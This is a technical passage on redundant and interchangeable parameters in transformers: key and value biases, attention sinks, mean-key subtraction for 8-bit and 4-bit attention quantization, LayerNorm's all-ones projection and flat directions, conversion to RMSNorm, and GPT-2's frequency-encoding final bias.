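Some models normalise each key before the dot product. If the bias comes first, the score becomes

(q + b_Q) · (kⱼ + b_K) / |kⱼ + b_K|,

apart from a learned gain and a constant factor. The key bias now changes each token's score by a different amount, because the length in the denominator depends on j. Take a query (1, 0) and keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose scores differ by 1. Adding (1, 0) to both keys gives (2, 0) and (1, 1). Without normalization, the scores still differ by 1. With normalization, the keys become (1, 0) and (0.707, 0.707), and the difference falls to 0.293.

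Normalising only the queries would leave the key bias redundant, because the cancellation works for any query. Normalising the layer's input would also leave it redundant, because the model does this before it computes the keys.

A different change affects the softmax itself. In some models each head has a learned number c, often called a sink, which adds a term to the denominator:

pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(c) + Σₗ exp(sₗ)).

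Adding a constant e^c to the softmax denominator makes the attention weights sum to less than one. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token, called a sink, with a fixed score c and a value of zero. Raising all the real scores by the same positive amount t while c stays fixed shifts weight from the sink to the real tokens. For example, if two real tokens and the sink all have a score of 0, each real token gets a third of the weight, for a total of 0.667. Raising both real scores by 2 increases that total to 0.937, although the ratio between the two tokens' weights stays the same.

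The constant b_Q · b_K is still redundant in such a head, because raising c by the same amount cancels it. The term q · b_K is not redundant, because it varies with the query, while c is the same for every query. The key bias therefore controls the total attention weight that each query places on the tokens.

Sigmoid attention computes each weight as σ(sⱼ + c), without normalizing over tokens. A key bias that raises all the scores by 2 would raise a weight of 0.018 to 0.119 and leave a weight near one almost unchanged. As with a sink, a learned constant c could absorb b_Q · b_K but not q · b_K. Gemma 2 soft-caps both its attention scores and its output logits with tanh. Capping the scores also gives the key bias an effect, for the same reason that capping the logits breaks their symmetry.

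Open models differ in which biases they have. Boué says that practitioners rarely include query, key or value biases, and Meta's Llama 3 has none of them. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 2024, has all three. Its successor, Qwen3, has none and normalises its queries and keys instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, from 2025, have all three biases and a learned sink in each head. Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss add the key bias before a rotary encoding, so removing it could change their outputs. The claim that key biases do nothing is therefore wrong for the newer models that still have them.

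### Subtracting the mean key before quantization

The cancellation has a practical use even in models without a key bias. It works for any vector that every key shares at the moment of the dot product, including one computed from the input. If k̄ is the mean key over the tokens of a sequence, then

q · (kⱼ − k̄) = q · kⱼ − q · k̄,

and the last term is the same for every j. (Here q and kⱼ include any biases and rotations.) Subtracting k̄ from every key leaves the attention weights exactly as they were.

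*SageAttention* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses this to speed up attention with 8-bit integers. Graphics processors multiply matrices of small integers faster than those of ordinary floating-point numbers. To convert a block of numbers, the method divides them by a common scale, chosen so that the largest absolute value becomes 127, and rounds each result to the nearest integer. One very large entry therefore makes the rounding coarse for the whole block.

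Keys tend to have large entries. Zhang and colleagues found that in some models each key is a large vector common to all tokens plus a small part specific to its token. The attention weights depend only on the small part, but the large part determines the quantization scale. A separate scale for each position in the key vector would help, but the dot product sums over those positions, so the different scales could not be factored out and the multiplication could not be done in integers.

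Let a single key entry have the values 100.2, 100.5, 99.9 and 99.8 for four tokens, and let the query entry be exactly 5. The quantization scale is 100.5/127, or about 0.79, so the first two keys both round to 127 and the last two to 126. Subtracting the mean, 100.1, before rounding leaves 0.1, 0.4, −0.2 and −0.3, and shrinks the scale to about 0.003.

| Attention weights | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
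|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 8-bit keys | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8-bit keys after subtracting the mean | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches on five models, quantising the queries and keys with one scale per block of tokens. FID measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, and the flow score measures a video's consistency over time.

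| Model and measure | Full precision | 8-bit | 8-bit, mean key subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, perplexity (lower is better) | 5.823 | 5.825 | 5.824 |
| CogVideoX, flow score (higher is better) | 3.768 | 2.014 | 3.718 |
| Unidiffuser, FID (lower is better) | 163.33 | 229.08 | 166.93 |
| UltraPixel, FID (lower is better) | 179.78 | 195.67 | 179.98 |
| TIMM image classifier, accuracy | 84.79% | 84.18% | 84.76% |

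Subtracting the mean recovered nearly all the loss in the video and image models, but Llama 2 had almost no loss to recover. Zhang and colleagues also report that when they directly quantised the attention weights and values as well as the queries and keys, Llama 2 fell to 25.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Given the perplexity result, the shared offset in the keys probably explains little of that drop.

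The subtraction reduced attention speed by only about 0.02% in CogVideoX and 0.19% in UltraPixel. The kernel (the program that runs attention on the graphics processor) does not need to compute q · k̄, because the softmax would cancel it.

With 4-bit integers, which run only from −7 to 7, large entries do more harm. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SageAttention2*, therefore subtract a mean from the queries too. Writing q̄ for the mean query of a block, they split each score into four terms:

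q · kⱼ = (q − q̄) · (kⱼ − k̄) + q̄ · (kⱼ − k̄) + (q − q̄) · k̄ + q̄ · k̄.

This is the bias expansion with q̄ in place of b_Q and k̄ in place of b_K. The last two terms are constant over j, so the method drops them. The second term varies with j, so the method computes it separately and adds it back. In the paper's 4-bit tests, subtracting both means gave the best accuracy, and subtracting only the mean query worked better than subtracting only the mean key.

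This technique no longer guaranteed a speed advantage by 2026. *VC-Attention* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) recompiled SageAttention2 for Nvidia's B200 processor and found that its 8-bit version ran slower than FlashAttention-4, a 16-bit kernel, because the exponentials in the softmax had become the bottleneck on the newer hardware. The paper's own 8-bit kernel replaced the exponentials with an approximation that takes less compute, and ran 1.59 times as fast as FlashAttention-4. It also subtracted means from the values, but had to add them back because the softmax does not cancel them.

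### Recentred keys in approximate attention

*WILDCAT* (Schröder and Mackey, 2026) subtracts the mean key for a different reason. It reduces the computation needed for long sequences by replacing the full set of keys with a small weighted selection. Subtracting the same vector from every key doesn't change the result of exact attention, but the accuracy of the approximation can depend on which vector is subtracted. One of the paper's error bounds grows exponentially with the squared length of the longest key, so removing a large shared offset can tighten it considerably.

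The algorithm subtracts the mean key k̄, selects keys and computes their weights, then adds k̄ back to the selected keys. This last step matters if a model later combines the compressed keys with keys from new tokens, because the shift cancels only if every key in the same softmax receives it. If the old keys lacked k̄ and the new ones still contained it, the new tokens' scores would be off by q · k̄ relative to the old ones.

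## LayerNorm's mean subtraction and the all-ones direction

LayerNorm, like softmax, gives the same output when the same amount is added to every entry of its input. In a transformer, some of the weights that write to the residual stream and some that read from it can therefore be shifted without changing the model's output. The shifts to the writing weights are pure translations, but the shifts to the reading weights depend on LayerNorm's learned gain.

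### Mean subtraction as a projection

Let x be a vector with d entries and mean μ, and let 1 be the vector of d ones. The entries of x sum to 1ᵀx, so LayerNorm's mean subtraction gives

x − μ1 = x − 11ᵀx/d = Px, where P = I − 11ᵀ/d.

In four dimensions, P has ¾ on its diagonal and −¼ everywhere else. The vector x = (5, 1, 3, −1) has mean 2, so Px = (3, −1, 1, −3). Adding 10 to every entry of x gives (15, 11, 13, 9), which has mean 12, so P maps it to (3, −1, 1, −3) as well.

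P is a projection. It sends the all-ones vector to zero and leaves any vector with mean zero unchanged, so applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe the whole normalization as removing the component of x along the all-ones direction, then rescaling what remains to length √d. In the example, (3, −1, 1, −3) becomes (1.342, −0.447, 0.447, −1.342), which has length 2.

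With a gain γ and a bias β, the full layer is

LN(x) = γ ⊙ Px / √(|Px|²/d + ε) + β,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Riechers (2024), in *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, derives an equivalent formula. Since x enters only through Px, LN(x + k1) = LN(x) for every number k, and ε does not disturb this.

### Constants that layers write to the residual stream

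In pre-norm transformers such as GPT-2, a LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the residual stream before each layer and before the unembedding. *Pre-RMSNorm and Pre-CRMSNorm Transformers* (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding any multiple of the all-ones vector to the stream therefore doesn't change the model's output. The added constant stays in the residual stream, but each LayerNorm subtracts it from its own copy.

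Attention and feedforward layers both end with a matrix A, which has d rows, and often a bias b. If a is the vector that A multiplies, the layer writes Aa + b to the stream. Now shift

A → A + 1rᵀ and b → b + s1

for any vector r and number s. The layer's output changes by (r · a + s)1. The amount varies from token to token, but it is the same for all d entries, so every later LayerNorm removes it. Neither r nor s depends on the current weights, which makes this a pure translation. Gradient flow therefore conserves the sum of each column of A and the sum of the entries of b.

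GPT-2 small has 12 layers, a width of 768 and feedforward layers with 3,072 hidden neurons. Its flat directions of this kind are:

| Parameters | Shift with no effect | Flat directions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output matrices | A constant added to one column | 9,216 |
| Feedforward output matrices | A constant added to one column | 36,864 |
| Biases of both | A constant added to one bias vector | 24 |
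| Position vectors | A constant added to one vector | 1,024 |
| Token embeddings | The same constant added to every vector | 1 |

If GPT-2 did not tie its input and output embeddings, adding a different constant to all the entries of each of its 50,257 input token vectors would not change the model's output. With tied embeddings, adding a constant k to every entry of one token's vector also changes that token's logit by k(h₁ + … + h_d), where h is the final hidden state. That sum is zero on every input only if the final LayerNorm has equal gains and a bias whose entries sum to zero. Otherwise, k must be the same for every token, so that all the logits shift equally and the softmax cancels the change.

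### Weights that read a normalized vector

Before the gain and bias are applied, the entries of LayerNorm's normalized vector n sum to zero. If a matrix W with m rows reads n directly, adding the same constant to every entry of a row leaves that row's output unchanged, because 1 · n = 0, where 1 is the all-ones vector. Each row therefore has one flat direction, and W has m. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) shows more generally that if a layer's inputs span only d′ of the d dimensions, its weight matrix has m(d − d′) flat directions. Mean-zero vectors span d − 1 dimensions, which again gives m. RMSNorm creates no such flat directions, because its outputs lie on a sphere, which spans all d dimensions.

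In practice, W reads h = γ ⊙ n + β. Let g be the vector with entries 1/γⱼ, assuming no gain is zero. Then

g · (h − β) = Σⱼ (1/γⱼ) γⱼnⱼ = Σⱼ nⱼ = 0.

The irrelevant direction is now 1/γ, entry by entry, instead of all-ones. Riechers derives this direction and also treats gains of exactly zero, for which the irrelevant directions are the coordinate axes of the zero-gain entries.

In the four-dimensional example, let γ = (1, 2, 4, 0.5). Then γ ⊙ n = (1.342, −0.894, 1.789, −0.671). Its entries sum to 1.565, but its inner product with g = (1, 0.5, 0.25, 2) is zero.

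The bias β adds a correction. Since g · h = g · β for every input, adding a multiple of g to a row of W changes that row's output by a constant, which the layer's own bias can absorb:

W → W + rgᵀ and b → b − (g · β)r,

where r is any vector with m entries. If β = (0, 0, 0, 1), then g · β = 2, so adding g to one row requires lowering that row's bias by 2.

A reading layer without a bias cannot make this correction, so it has the symmetry only if g · β = 0. The key biases in GPT-2 need no correction, because adding the same constant to every key has no effect on attention.

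The unembedding also takes a normalized vector as input. With V tokens and an output bias, LayerNorm gives it V flat directions, one for each token's row. The combination that adds g to every row is already among the d + 1 directions that softmax provides, so the total is V + d. Many language models have no output bias. In these models, if the final LayerNorm has a bias β and g · β is not zero, LayerNorm adds no flat directions beyond the d that softmax provides.

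Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, compared 1/γ with the direction in which the final norm's output varies least. With random weights, the two agreed to four decimal places in all nine LayerNorm models tested, while five RMSNorm models had no such fixed direction. This test could not distinguish 1/γ from all-ones if the gains were still at their usual starting value of one. A more informative test used eight training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B. Across these, the measured direction's cosine with 1/γ stayed at or above 0.998, while its cosine with all-ones fell from 1.000 to 0.991.

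The gains vary much more in some vision models. The cosine between 1/γ and all-ones was 0.56 in DINOv2-base, 0.045 in DINOv3-ViT-L and 0.007 in ViT-B/16, and the measured direction matched 1/γ in all three. (With 768 positive gains, the cosine would be at least 0.036, so some of ViT-B/16's gains must be negative.) The algebra guarantees this match, and *Dead Directions* (2026) proves that it still holds with the ε used in LayerNorm code. The measurements are mainly useful for showing how far all-ones can be from the correct direction in a trained model.

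### Why the 1/γ shift has no conserved quantity

The reading-side shift is a compensated shift because both its direction and its bias correction depend on other parameters. If training raises the second gain in the example from 2 to 4, the old direction (1, 0.5, 0.25, 2) has an inner product of −0.447 with γ ⊙ n, so a shift along it would change the output. The new direction is (1, 0.25, 0.25, 2).

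Leave out the biases and take one row w of W. At fixed gains, the gradient is orthogonal to the shift, which means Σⱼ (1/γⱼ) ∂L/∂wⱼ = 0. The natural candidate for a conserved quantity is Σⱼ wⱼ/γⱼ. Under gradient flow, its rate of change is

−Σⱼ (wⱼ/γⱼ²) dγⱼ/dt,

which is zero if the gains are frozen but generally not if they are trained. The field fails the closedness test for the same reason: its wⱼ-component, 1/γⱼ, has derivative −1/γⱼ² with respect to γⱼ, while its γⱼ-component is zero. If all gains start at one and the LayerNorm bias starts at zero, the sum of each row of W at first has a rate of change of exactly zero. It can start to drift once the gains and the LayerNorm bias move.

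A criterion from Marcotte and colleagues shows that no other function can replace this candidate. A conserved function must stay constant along every gradient that a dataset can produce, and along the Lie brackets of those gradients, which are the new directions that come from alternating between them. Suppose a reading layer has gains but no biases, at least three inputs, and at least two outputs that the loss can push independently. Let Xᵢⱼ be the direction that moves wᵢⱼ in proportion to γⱼ and γⱼ in proportion to wᵢⱼ. For one row i, the possible gradients are combinations of the Xᵢⱼ whose coefficients sum to zero, because the normalized inputs sum to zero. Taking brackets twice, however, produces each Xᵢⱼ by itself. Unrestricted inputs would give the same directions, so the layer has the same conservation laws as it would with RMSNorm, even though LayerNorm adds one symmetry per row.

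This problem doesn't arise on the writing side because LayerNorm applies its gain after subtracting the mean. LayerScale is an exception. Some vision transformers use it to multiply each layer's output by a learned vector λ before adding that output to the stream. The free direction in each column of the output matrix is then 1/λ, and the shift is no longer a pure translation.

### Designs that break the symmetry

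RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, without subtracting their mean. It turns (3, −1, 1, −3) into (1.342, −0.447, 0.447, −1.342), as LayerNorm does. But adding 2 to every entry gives (5, 1, 3, −1), which RMSNorm turns into (1.667, 0.333, 1, −0.333).

The all-ones direction is not special in an RMSNorm model. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that reversing the signs of any set of residual-stream entries preserves the function such a model computes, if the neighbouring weights are adjusted to match. Reversing half the signs turns the all-ones vector into a mix of ones and minus ones. LayerNorm only allows reversing all the signs at once. When Sweeney applied independent sign changes to GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, a logit changed by up to 105.8. Permitted changes in seven other models altered the logits by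 at most 0.000128.

Post-norm transformers, including the original 2017 design and BERT, normalise after each addition:

x_next = LN(x + F(x)).

Adding a constant to every coordinate of F's output still has no effect, because a LayerNorm follows immediately, so the output matrices keep their flat directions. But the next layer takes γ ⊙ n + β as input without another LayerNorm, so a constant added at that point changes its queries, keys and values. The token embeddings can shift without changing the output only if the model normalises them before the first attention layer, as BERT does.

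A pre-norm model also loses the symmetry if any component reads the residual stream without applying LayerNorm first. For example, if an extra output head reads the stream directly, adding k to every entry of the stream changes each of the head's outputs by k times the sum of the corresponding row of weights.

*Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (Guo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives a general test for whether earlier weights can take over a LayerNorm's mean subtraction. The test traces the LayerNorm's input backwards through additions and scalar multiplications. It succeeds if every path ends at a linear layer or at an operation whose output already has mean zero, and fails if any path reaches a concatenation or a nonlinear function such as ReLU.

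Dropout can break the symmetry, but only during training. It sets random entries of a vector to zero and scales up the rest. At a dropout rate of 10%, a constant shift of 1 becomes 0 in about a tenth of the entries and 1.11 in the others, and subtracting the mean does not remove that pattern. Jiang and colleagues note that the original training recipe for vision transformers applies dropout at the end of each layer, just before the layer's output is added to the stream. The later DeiT recipe does not apply dropout there.

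### Turning a LayerNorm network into an RMSNorm network

LayerNorm is RMSNorm applied to a centred vector, as *Activation-Adjacent Layer Normalization* (2026) writes it. With the gain and bias included,

LN(x) = γ ⊙ RMSNorm(Px) + β,

where RMSNorm here has no gain of its own. If x already has mean zero, P does nothing and can be left out. Jiang and colleagues use this to convert a pre-norm transformer:

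1. Subtract the mean from each vector that enters the first layer.
2. Replace every output matrix A with PA and its bias b with Pb.
3. Replace each LayerNorm with RMSNorm, keeping any gain and bias.

The first two steps move the model along its writing-side flat directions until everything in the residual stream has mean zero, so the third step doesn't change the model's output. To reverse the conversion, one can add any constant to each column of the output matrices before restoring LayerNorm. Jiang and colleagues suggest random constants, since the original column means don't affect the output.

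The last entry of a vector with mean zero is minus the sum of the others, so it can be dropped. A LayerNorm transformer of width d is therefore equivalent to one of width d − 1 with a slightly modified RMSNorm. The smaller width can run more slowly, because graphics processors often handle 1,024 entries more efficiently than 1,023.

Converting the large vision transformer ViT-H/14 did not change its accuracy on the ImageNet validation set. Across the models that Jiang and colleagues tested, conversion cut inference time by 1% to 10%. Normalization took less than 1% of inference time in their GPT-3-style models of XL size and above, so converting those could save little. Guo and colleagues found that every LayerNorm in GPT-2, BERT, ViT, Phi, BLOOM and OPT passes their test, and they measured savings of 2% to 12%.

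*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) uses the same identity to compare models. After the conversion, once neighbouring weights have absorbed the gains, adjusting the weights can undo any rotation of the residual stream. With the help of such rotations, the paper finds straight low-loss paths between independently trained GPT-2 models.

The original and converted models compute the same function, but further training can make their functions differ. In the RMSNorm version, the gradient generally has a component along the all-ones direction, so the output matrices would not stay centred. Guo and colleagues prevent this by applying P to the weights throughout training, which makes the two versions train identically if there is no dropout.

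### How large the all-ones component is in trained models

Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector. The last column shows the cosine of the average angle, which gives the all-ones component as a fraction of the residual stream vector's length.

| Model | Norm | Average angle | Cosine |
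|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | LayerNorm | 101.48° | −0.199 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | LayerNorm | 89.63° | 0.006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 89.88° | 0.002 |
| GPT-J 6B | LayerNorm | 88.74° | 0.022 |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm | 89.27° | 0.013 |
| Llama 2 7B | RMSNorm | 89.47° | 0.009 |
| Llama 3 8B | RMSNorm | 90.01° | −0.0002 |

In every model except GPT-2 XL, mean subtraction removes almost nothing. Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is redundant and recommend RMSNorm. The angles from the LayerNorm models only weakly support this, because models that compute the same function can have different angles. Adding constants to the columns of an output matrix could give Pythia a large all-ones component, and centring GPT-2 XL would bring its angle to exactly 90°, without changing either model's predictions.

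Even if the component is small, deleting the subtraction from a trained model may not be safe. Without the subtraction, each output of a layer that reads a stream with mean μ and standard deviation σ would change by roughly (μ/σ) Σⱼ wⱼγⱼ. Adding a multiple of 1/γ to a row w of that layer's weights, with the matching bias correction, leaves a LayerNorm model's function unchanged but can make this sum arbitrarily large. Two equivalent models could therefore respond very differently to the deletion. Gupta and colleagues measured angles and did not test the models with the subtraction removed.

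The Llama angles are better evidence, because the all-ones component does affect the output of an RMSNorm model. They show that two large models trained without mean subtraction did not develop a large all-ones component, so mean subtraction would have had little to remove. The same would be expected for an arbitrary direction, since a random vector in 4,096 dimensions is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to any fixed vector.

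These angles don't show whether mean subtraction helps a model learn. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed that LayerNorm works because it rescales its inputs, and found that RMSNorm worked about as well as LayerNorm or better. Guo and colleagues' small experiments had mixed results. A translation model trained with RMSNorm lagged behind one trained with LayerNorm after the first 100 epochs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, accuracy was 57.3% with LayerNorm and 57.1% with RMSNorm. When they fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter language model, RMSNorm had a slightly lower test loss (0.2526 against 0.2553). Mean subtraction may help some small models, but large language models can clearly train well without it.

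*Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek and most other open-weight language models released after 2023 use RMSNorm, and Shirodkar and Narayanan list Google's Gemma 4 among the RMSNorm models. The symmetries in this section therefore mostly apply to older language models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, and to many image models. Standard vision transformers still use LayerNorm. Many diffusion transformers, which generate images, use an adaptive version that computes γ and β from the current denoising step and the requested content. The writing-side shifts still leave the output of these models unchanged, but in general no fixed shift of the reading weights does, because 1/γ changes with the input.

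## Biases that a neighbouring layer can absorb

Two biases are interchangeable when both add a constant to the same quantity and nothing else uses that quantity between the two additions. Usually a weight matrix W separates them, so shifting the first bias by δ requires shifting the second by −Wδ to cancel the effect. Most of the shifts in this section are therefore compensated shifts.

### Two linear maps in a row

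Suppose one linear layer feeds directly into another:

y = A(Wx + b) + c = AWx + (Ab + c).

The output depends on the two biases only through Ab + c, so for any vector δ the shift

b → b + δ and c → c − Aδ

changes nothing. If b has m entries, this gives m flat directions. The small network a(wx + b) + c from the start is the case m = 1.

The outer bias c can always absorb the inner bias b, by replacing c with Ab + c and then setting b to zero. The reverse can fail, for example when A has ten rows and three columns. Ab then lies in a subspace of at most three dimensions within the ten-dimensional output space, and most values of c lie outside it.

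A nonlinear function between the layers usually removes the redundancy. With ReLU, raising b shifts a neuron's output by a fixed amount only if the neuron stays positive on every input.

A residual stream can also prevent a neighbouring layer from absorbing a bias. The output biases of two successive transformer layers both add a constant to the stream, but the second layer's input includes only the first constant. In a simplified transformer with only attention layers and no normalization, a constant in the stream also passes directly to the unembedding. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) note in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that biases in such models mostly act as biases on the logits. They have other effects because later heads also use the constant to compute queries and keys.

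### Biases before BatchNorm and LayerNorm

For each neuron, BatchNorm subtracts the mean over a batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and applies a learned gain γ and bias β. If a neuron has the values 1, 2 and 6 on three examples, subtracting the mean leaves −2, −1 and 3. Adding a bias of 10 changes the values to 11, 12 and 16, but subtracting the mean still leaves −2, −1 and 3.

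A bias just before BatchNorm therefore has no effect during training, and its gradient is zero. Changing this bias is a pure translation symmetry, with one flat direction per neuron. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the method in *Batch Normalization*, where they drop this bias and use β instead.

The symmetry changes after training, when Ioffe and Szegedy replace the batch mean with a fixed mean estimated from the training data so that an example's output no longer depends on the rest of its batch. Raising the earlier bias alone by δ now raises BatchNorm's output by γδ/√(Var + ε), where Var is the stored variance, and so changes the network's predictions. Raising the stored mean by δ or lowering β by γδ/√(Var + ε) cancels this change.

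LayerNorm subtracts the mean over each vector's entries, whereas BatchNorm subtracts each entry's mean over the batch. LayerNorm therefore cancels only the mean of a preceding bias vector's entries. A bias vector with 768 entries has 768 flat directions before BatchNorm and one before LayerNorm.

### A bias that grows without limit

The gradient of a bias before BatchNorm is zero only if the calculation includes the bias's effect on the mean. Ioffe and Szegedy show what happens otherwise. Their example layer adds a learned bias b to its input u and subtracts the mean over the training data:

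x̂ = u + b − E[u + b].

Suppose the training code treats the mean as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. It then changes b by some Δb in proportion to −∂ℓ/∂x̂, expecting the loss to fall. But the mean rises by Δb as well:

u + (b + Δb) − E[u + (b + Δb)] = u + b − E[u + b].

The output and the loss stay the same, so the next step computes the same false gradient and b moves again. If that gradient averages −1 and the learning rate is 0.01, b reaches 1,000 after 100,000 steps. Ioffe and Szegedy saw models blow up in early experiments that computed the normalization outside the gradient step, and they say dividing by the standard deviation can make the problem worse.

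Raising the bias b by one raises every x in the batch and the batch mean by one, so no normalized value x̂ changes. The correct gradient includes both effects, so the derivative of the loss with respect to b is exactly zero. BatchNorm as published backpropagates through the batch mean, so its gradient does not change b.

The runaway also depends on the false gradient staying away from zero. A trainable β after the normalization would tend to stop the runaway, because β's gradient is the sum of the same derivatives, up to a factor of the gain, and training pushes that sum towards zero.

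### The value bias in attention

If every value vector contains the same bias b_V, and the attention weights aⱼ sum to one, then

Σⱼ aⱼ(vⱼ + b_V) = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b_V.

The bias comes out unchanged, whatever the weights are. The layer then multiplies by its output matrix W_O and adds an output bias b_O, so it contributes the constant W_O b_V + b_O. (Here b_V joins the value biases of all the heads into one vector.) This is the two-layer case again, with the shift

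b_V → b_V + δ and b_O → b_O − W_O δ.

Namazifar and colleagues derive the first step and conclude that the value bias plays a very important role, but their formula leaves out the output matrix and its bias. When they set the value biases to random values and kept b_O unchanged, the models' accuracy fell sharply. This shows that the constant W_O b_V + b_O matters, but not that a model needs b_V to produce it.

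In *BEFT*, Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025) carry the derivation through the output matrix and test the result. They fine-tuned OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, training either the value biases or the output biases. Over five random seeds, accuracy averaged 93.1% with the value biases and 93.0% with the output biases. The accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other on four seeds and 0.8 points apart on the fifth. The two biases can produce the same constants, but gradient descent reaches them by different paths, so some difference between runs is expected.

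In the same paper, Huang and colleagues trained the value, query and key biases of BERT-base separately, with little training data. The model averaged 64.5 on GLUE with its value biases trained, 57.8 with its query biases and 53.5 with its key biases. The key biases are redundant, so the last score presumably reflects only the newly trained classification layer.

The absorption fails when the attention weights don't sum to one. If they sum to S, the value bias contributes S·b_V, which no fixed output bias can replace when S varies. This happens in heads with a learned sink, which GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have, according to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026). Dropout on the attention weights has a similar effect during training.

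*Retrieval-Centric Deep Learning in Growing Nonparametric Neural Networks* (2026) studies a model that stores its values directly, takes their softmax-weighted average and adds a bias. Adding ξ to every stored value and subtracting ξ from the bias leaves the output unchanged. Since ξ doesn't pass through a weight matrix, this is a pure translation, and gradient flow on the values and the bias conserves the sum of the stored values minus the bias.

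### Why the value and output biases have no such conserved quantity

Let g be the gradient for b_O on one batch and G the gradient for W_O. The value bias reaches the output only through W_O b_V, so its gradient is W_Oᵀg. One step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes the changes

b_O → b_O − ηg, b_V → b_V − ηW_Oᵀg and W_O → W_O − ηG.

The inner product of the parameters with the shift direction suggests the candidate

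C = b_V − W_Oᵀb_O.

If W_O is frozen, both terms of C change by −ηW_Oᵀg and the difference stays fixed. If W_O is trained, substituting the three updates gives

C → C + ηGᵀ(b_O − ηg).

The extra term is Gᵀ times the new output bias, and it need not stay at zero. The theorem of Kunin and colleagues doesn't help either, because its extra condition for a shift by δ requires b_O · Gδ to be zero, which is the same obstacle.

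No cleverer formula can repair this, as the Lie-bracket criterion of Marcotte and colleagues again shows. Consider the attention layer by itself and give it a zero vector for every token, so that its output is W_O b_V + b_O. The gradient of output entry i, call it Xᵢ, changes three things:

- entry i of b_O, by one;
- b_V, by row i of W_O;
- row i of W_O, by b_V.

The bracket of Xᵢ and Xₖ rotates rows i and k of W_O into each other. The bracket of that rotation with Xₖ gives, up to sign, Xᵢ without its change to b_O. Subtracting this from Xᵢ, with the signs matched, leaves a direction that changes only entry i of b_O. A conserved function must be constant along each such direction, so it can't depend on the output bias.

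The value bias does appear in a conservation law, though one with a different origin. For a single head without biases, Marcotte and colleagues prove that at typical weights every conservation law is a function of two matrices, W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ and W_VW_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O. A bias is just the weight on an extra input that always equals one, so a value bias turns the second matrix into

W_VW_Vᵀ + b_Vb_Vᵀ − W_OᵀW_O.

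This quantity comes from the freedom to change the basis inside the head. The bias shift itself gives only a relation between the biases' rates of change, db_V/dt = W_Oᵀ db_O/dt. *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow* (2022) reports a similar result for rotations of a hidden layer, which yield a differential equation instead of a conserved quantity.

### LayerNorm's learned bias

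In the notation of the previous section, LayerNorm's output is γ ⊙ n + β. If the next layer has a weight matrix W and a bias b, it computes

W(γ ⊙ n + β) + b = W(γ ⊙ n) + (Wβ + b).

Raising the LayerNorm bias β by δ and lowering the next linear layer's bias b by Wδ leaves that layer's output unchanged. When several weight matrices take their input from the same LayerNorm, each needs its own bias correction. In GPT-2, the LayerNorm before attention feeds the queries, keys and values, so the query and value biases must both change, but the key bias can stay the same because it is redundant.

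Neighbouring layers cannot absorb LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation, but they can absorb the rest. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that this includes the mean subtraction, gain and bias. They add that a trained BatchNorm is linear, so neighbouring layers can absorb all of it.

### What GPT-2's final bias encodes

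GPT-2's last LayerNorm feeds the unembedding, which has no bias to absorb β. The logits are

z = W(γ ⊙ n) + Wβ,

and the second term is the same on every input. In effect, β gives each token i a fixed logit bias wᵢ · β. These biases are not free to take any values, since β has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues found in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) that this term largely encodes how common each word is. They deleted β from four sizes of GPT-2 and compared each model's average prediction with the word frequencies in its training data. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, which is zero when they match, and the perplexity, where lower is better. The last column is the rank correlation between wᵢ · β and word frequency.

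| GPT-2 size | KL, with β | KL, without β | Perplexity, with β | Perplexity, without β | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 | 0.78 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 | 0.43 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 | 0.61 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 | 0.70 |

Without β, the models gave rare words too much probability and common words too little. The effect is strong in the small model and slight in the two largest. The rank correlation between β's logit biases and word frequency does not weaken to match, but it ignores the size of the biases, so GPT-2 XL's β can still order words by frequency while contributing much less to the predictions.

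When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine-learning papers, the bias shifted as expected. Its correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, while its correlation with word frequency in the original data fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The researchers also found that halving β in GPT-2 large made its generated text more varied but raised perplexity from 12.7 to 12.9.

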